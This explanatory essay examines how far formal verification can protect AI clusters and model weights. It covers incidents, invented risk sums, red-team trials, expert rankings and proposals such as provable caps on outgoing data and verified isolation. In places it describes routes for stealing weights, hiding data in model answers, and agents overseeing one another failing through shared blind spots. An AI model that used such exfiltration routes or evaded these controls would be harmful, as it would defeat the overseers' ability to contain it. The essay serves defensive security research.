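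Insiders can steal secrets without breaking into anything. In January 2026 a US jury convicted the former Google engineer Linwei Ding of economic espionage and theft of trade secrets about the company's AI chips and data centres. He had pasted confidential material into a note-taking app on his work laptop, saved the notes as PDFs and uploaded them to a personal account. Gekker and colleagues cite this case and that of North Korean hackers who got remote jobs at American companies. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) notes that someone can pass on certain design ideas in a brief conversation or pick them up from a screen.

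The 2023 ChatGPT leak is the only incident here whose original fault a correctness proof could have prevented. A cancelled request could leave its answer waiting on a shared connection to the cache, and the next user's request then received it. A proof that each request receives only its own answer would have ruled this out, but the bug was in an ordinary Python library, and nobody has verified that layer.

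| Incident | How it began | Was a layer of a kind that now has proofs on the path? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| PyTorch nightly builds, 2022 | Package with a misleading name | No |
| Google trade secrets, 2022–23 | Employee | No |
| ChatGPT leak, 2023 | Fault in a cache library | No, though a proof of that library would have helped |
| Ray clusters, from 2023 | Job interface without authentication | Only after entry, to protect other systems |
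| Ultralytics, 2024 | Build process | No |
| AWS outage, 2025 | AI tool with broad permissions | No, though an analysis of access policies might have helped |
| LiteLLM, 2026 | Stolen publishing credentials | Only after entry, to protect other systems |
| McKinsey, 2026 | Interface without a login | No |

No one got in through an operating-system kernel, hypervisor, compiler or cipher in any of the eight cases. The same pattern appears outside AI. RAND's *Tipping the Cyber Balance* (2026) describes a major hack that began at a remote access portal without multi-factor authentication, the second check many services require after a password.

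Still, these cases probably understate the importance of the lower layers. Cryptocurrency miners are easy to notice, but an intelligence service that used an unknown hypervisor flaw to copy a model's weights would try to leave no trace, and the victim might not publish what it found. The container-toolkit bugs and the KVM flaw that Vercel confirmed in October show that the lower layers do have flaws. Attackers have had little reason to use them against companies that leave a job interface open to the internet. As companies close these easier routes, more attackers will have to exploit the lower layers.

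### If each layer is a separate way in

A sum with invented numbers makes the sceptic's argument precise. Suppose that a cluster faces four independent routes of attack, each of which gives the attacker everything, with these chances of success in a given year:

```
framework                  30%
stolen credentials         20%
operating-system kernel     3%
hypervisor                  2%

chance that all four fail  =  0.70 * 0.80 * 0.97 * 0.98  =  0.532
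total risk                 =  1 - 0.532                  =  46.8%
```

Suppose that proofs remove the last two routes completely. The total risk would fall to 1 − 0.70 × 0.80, or 44%, a drop of less than three percentage points. If the company instead left both lower layers unchanged and halved the risk from its framework, the total would fall to 35.4%, an improvement about four times as large.

One response is to verify the serving framework. *From Formal Methods to Fuzzing and Back* (2026) describes Keystone, a project involving Imperial College London and the Swiss university EPFL, which aims to build serving software for language models with machine-checked guarantees. ARIA funds it under the call that now covers the inference stack. The project focuses on denial of service and on isolation failures between users whose requests share a GPU. Keystone has only just started, and it would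 not stop an attacker with a valid password, but it aims to address a much larger part of the total risk than another verified operating-system kernel would.

The independence assumption also overstates the benefit of every defence in the calculation, because an attacker who finds one route closed can spend the saved time on another. Removing the hypervisor flaw would mainly delay a determined group that keeps trying until something works.

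### If escape is a necessary second step

The picture changes if a broken framework gives the attacker only one compartment. To reach anything valuable, the attacker must then also break the isolation around it. Suppose that this succeeds half the time with ordinary software and 5% of the time with a verified layer:

```
ordinary isolation:   30% * 50%  =  15%
verified isolation:   30% *  5%  =  1.5%
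```

If stolen credentials still give the attacker everything in 20% of years, the total risk falls from 32% to 21.2%. This reduction is almost four times the one from perfect lower layers in the previous calculation, even though this proof is imperfect. Credentials account for nearly all of the remaining risk, so further work on isolation would achieve little until the company dealt with them.

If each password or key gave access to only one compartment, someone who stole one would also need to escape that compartment, and the total would fall from 23.5% to 2.5%. Few clusters work this way, because they need administrators, whose accounts usually reach every compartment.

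The 5% is also optimistic for machines with GPUs. Suppose the attacker can escape through an unverified GPU driver in 30% of attempts, independently of the rest of the isolation. Even with the verified layer, the chance of escape is then 1 − 0.95 × 0.70, or 33.5%, and the risk from the framework route is about 10%.

| Arrangement | Yearly risk before | Yearly risk after |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Separate routes, both lower layers made perfect | 46.8% | 44.0% |
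| Separate routes, framework risk halved | 46.8% | 35.4% |
| Framework attacker must escape, isolation verified | 32.0% | 21.2% |
| Same, but the GPU driver offers another way out | 35.6% | 28.0% |
| Framework attacker and credential thief must both escape, isolation verified | 23.5% | 2.5% |

The row that applies depends on where the company keeps what the attacker wants. In an ordinary vLLM server, the process that handles requests can also access the weights and every user's prompts. An attacker who takes over that process can reach them without escaping it, so verified isolation protects only what is kept elsewhere. The LiteLLM attack was worse for a similar reason. The compartment that ran the library often contained keys to everything else.

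A service that runs customers' code is at the other extreme. Customers can already run anything inside the compartment, so an attacker who is a customer doesn't need to break in first. The total risk is therefore the chance of escape, and cutting that chance from 50% to 5% cuts the total risk tenfold. The same applies to an AI agent that writes and runs its own code.

A company can also move a system from one row to another by putting the keys, logs and network gateway in separate compartments, as in the seL4 design described earlier. An attacker on the serving machine then has to cross a verified boundary to reach them, so the proof adds a lot of security where it previously added little.

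### What attackers and testers found in verified systems

These percentages are invented, and nobody has measured how much a proof lowers the chance of escape. The closest thing to an experiment is DARPA's High-Assurance Cyber Military Systems programme (HACMS), which began in 2012. It paid a red team, a group of professional attackers, to try to take over a small quadcopter and Little Bird, an unmanned helicopter built by Boeing. The red team easily took over the original quadcopter.

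Other teams then rebuilt the software by writing flight code in languages that rule out memory errors, proving properties of the critical parts, and separating those parts from everything else. On Little Bird, seL4 kept the flight-critical software apart from a Linux partition that handled the camera. In 2015 the red team had six weeks with the helicopter and started with access to the camera partition, but it couldn't break out of the partition or disrupt the flight.

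This is useful evidence for the two-step sum, because DARPA gave the attackers the first step and tested only the second. An opinion article in Defense One (2025) overstates the result by calling the quadcopter's software "unbreakable". Six weeks without a break-in is a good result for a small machine, but an intelligence service might spend years on an AI cluster. The trial also changed several things at once and didn't test the new design without the proofs, so nobody can tell how much of the improvement came from the proofs. An AI cluster also has a GPU driver with millions of lines of code, a stream of new Python packages and thousands of employees with passwords, none of which a drone has.

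Pedro Fonseca and colleagues looked for faults in verified software directly in *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems* (2017). They reviewed and tested three systems, IronFleet, Verdi and Chapar, whose developers had proved that they keep data consistent across several machines. They found 16 bugs, some of which crashed servers or returned wrong results to clients:

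| Location | Bugs |
| --- | --- |
| Unverified code connecting the proved part to the network, disk and clients | 11 |
| Specification | 3 |
| Verification tools | 2 |

Fonseca and colleagues found no mistakes in the protocols that the developers had proved correct, even though such protocols are hard to get right. The 16 bugs they found came from false assumptions about the surroundings, such as what the operating system or network would do. The pattern is the same in seL4 and CompCert. Because most of the bugs were at the boundary between verified and unverified code, the researchers knew where to look, and they built a testing tool that could detect 13 of the 16 automatically.

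A verified layer probably makes escape much less likely, and the remaining risk is concentrated in the parts around it, which on an AI server include the GPU driver, the configuration and the boot code. A company that paid for the proof but didn't test those parts would be wasting some of its money. Newer projects include such tests. Antithesis' *Verifying formal models of Raft implementations* (2026) covers two widely used libraries that keep copies of data consistent, and includes trace validation, the kind of check that AWS's PObserve runs on logs.

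A proof also adds no security to machines that don't run the verified code. *How Could Formal Verification Help with Cyber Resilience?* gives the example of miTLS, a verified TLS library that took ten years to develop. Few programs use it, partly because they would need rewriting to replace OpenSSL with it. If the same credentials work on every machine in a cluster, an attacker can start with one that doesn't run the verified code, so converting some of the machines adds less security than their share of the cluster would suggest.

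### Where security specialists rank formal verification

In a June 2026 study, RAND set out to determine whether formal methods could "meaningfully secure the infrastructure on which artificial intelligence runs", according to *Verified Machine Learning Infrastructure* (2026), a Society Speaks discussion page about the study. RAND researchers also worked with the security company Irregular and others on the July agenda by Gekker and colleagues, which compares formal verification with other ways to improve AI security.

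The team began with five interviews and a list of about 60 possible projects. At a workshop, 14 specialists from industry, government and civil society added ideas and rated each project's importance. Seven others estimated how much effort each project would take, and the team counted existing work. It then combined the three measures into a cost-effectiveness score.

Formal verification ranked ninth for importance, behind permission rules for AI agents in third place and confidential computing in fourth. It missed the top ten for cost-effectiveness, where cheaper measures tended to rank higher, such as a shared library of security resources, red-team standards and incident response plans.

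These rankings agree fairly well with the incidents above, where better permissions would have helped more often than a proof. But they are the opinions of only 14 people, recruited partly through the researchers' own networks, and averages from so few can't show whether ninth place should have been sixth or twelfth. The researchers also disclose that one of them co-founded a company whose products match some of the recommendations, including formal verification. If that interest had any influence, it would have favoured verification.

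The effort scores may already be out of date, because the specialists gave them before Claude's 239 theorems about open-source libraries appeared in October. Formal verification would probably seem more worth the effort now. Gekker and colleagues expected such a change, arguing that AI coding agents could make proofs practical for many more components.

Their main reason for wanting proofs is the growing number of AI agents inside the companies. People won't be able to watch most of what these agents do. A company can ask one agent to approve another's actions, but two agents with similar training may share blind spots and fall for the same malicious input. A verified limit on what an agent can do fails for different reasons than a model does, so it is a more independent check.

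### Provable limits on outgoing data

The agenda's most concrete proposal is a proof that a computer, program or AI agent cannot send more than a set amount of data to the outside world. For a whole cluster, the theorem might have this form:

```
for every period of 24 hours, whatever the software inside does
    (bytes sent from the cluster to outside networks)  <=  B
```

This suits formal verification unusually well because the specification fits on two lines and the proof can assume that everything inside the cluster is hostile, including vLLM, the GPU driver and the model. The limit holds whether the attacker got in through a poisoned package or a stolen password, as long as the password doesn't also control the gateway. It would therefore reduce the two largest terms in the sums above, which a verified hypervisor barely changes.

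With a limit of 10 gigabytes of outbound data per day, copying out one terabyte of weights would take 100 days. An attacker who first compressed them from 16 bits per weight to 4, losing some quality, would need 25 days, and the company would have that long to notice. A text service could work within this limit, since a billion tokens a day at about four bytes each come to 4 gigabytes, but a video service could not.

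The limit has to apply to the cluster's total outbound traffic. If 1,000 servers each had an allowance of 10 gigabytes a day, an attacker who controlled them all could send out the terabyte in less than two and a half hours. LionsOS can already cap the traffic of one machine, but a cluster-wide guarantee also requires a proof that no path avoids the gateway, which means verifying the network's configuration as well as the gateway's code. Traffic between machines in the cluster wouldn't count towards the limit, so training could continue at full speed.

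Gekker and colleagues add that an AI company has an advantage over a cloud provider because it can inspect all of its own agents' traffic, whereas a provider is supposed to keep out of its customers' data. They also suggest verified logs that an intruder cannot alter or leave incomplete, and a tool that sets up the network from an operator's rules and proves that it follows them. A rule might be "agent A can communicate with agent B but not agent C". Either the logs or the tool could have helped with some of the incidents above, most of which involved permissions that nobody had examined closely.

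A limit on outbound data protects only large secrets. Ding's documents would have fit within any practical limit, as would an encryption key. An attacker could also hide data in the model's ordinary answers, though only as fast as the limit allows. Inspecting the answers can make this harder, but a proof about byte counts can't rule it out.

The encrypted links between sites also need to be secure. WireGuard, which is part of Linux, creates such links. Its handshake code has to process messages from strangers, so unlike most verified components, it can be the first thing an outsider reaches. Galois' *High Voltage* describes an attempt to verify the roughly 1,200 lines involved, using AI tools and funding from RAND. A proof would establish that the deployed code is memory-safe and follows the protocol.

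### A data centre designed around the proofs

RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (2026) takes the two-step idea furthest. It proposes facilities for running trained models that are meant to withstand attacks by the most capable states. The design strictly partitions the system and connects some partitions through data diodes, which physically restrict data to one direction. Partitions that have to exchange messages use formally verified protocols. The design leaves out every feature the facility doesn't need, which also leaves less to prove.

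In such a building, a flaw in the serving software would rarely be enough to steal the weights. The attacker would still have to get them across a boundary enforced by a small, formally verified program or by hardware that passes data in only one direction. The design also restricts physical access, a protection that proofs about software can't replace.

RAND says that operators could build these facilities now with proven technology, and recommends them for national security, emergency response and pilot projects. They are less flexible because the software stays fixed, outside connections are limited, and few people may enter. A company that changes its serving code every day and lets thousands of employees and agents use its newest models could not work under these restrictions.
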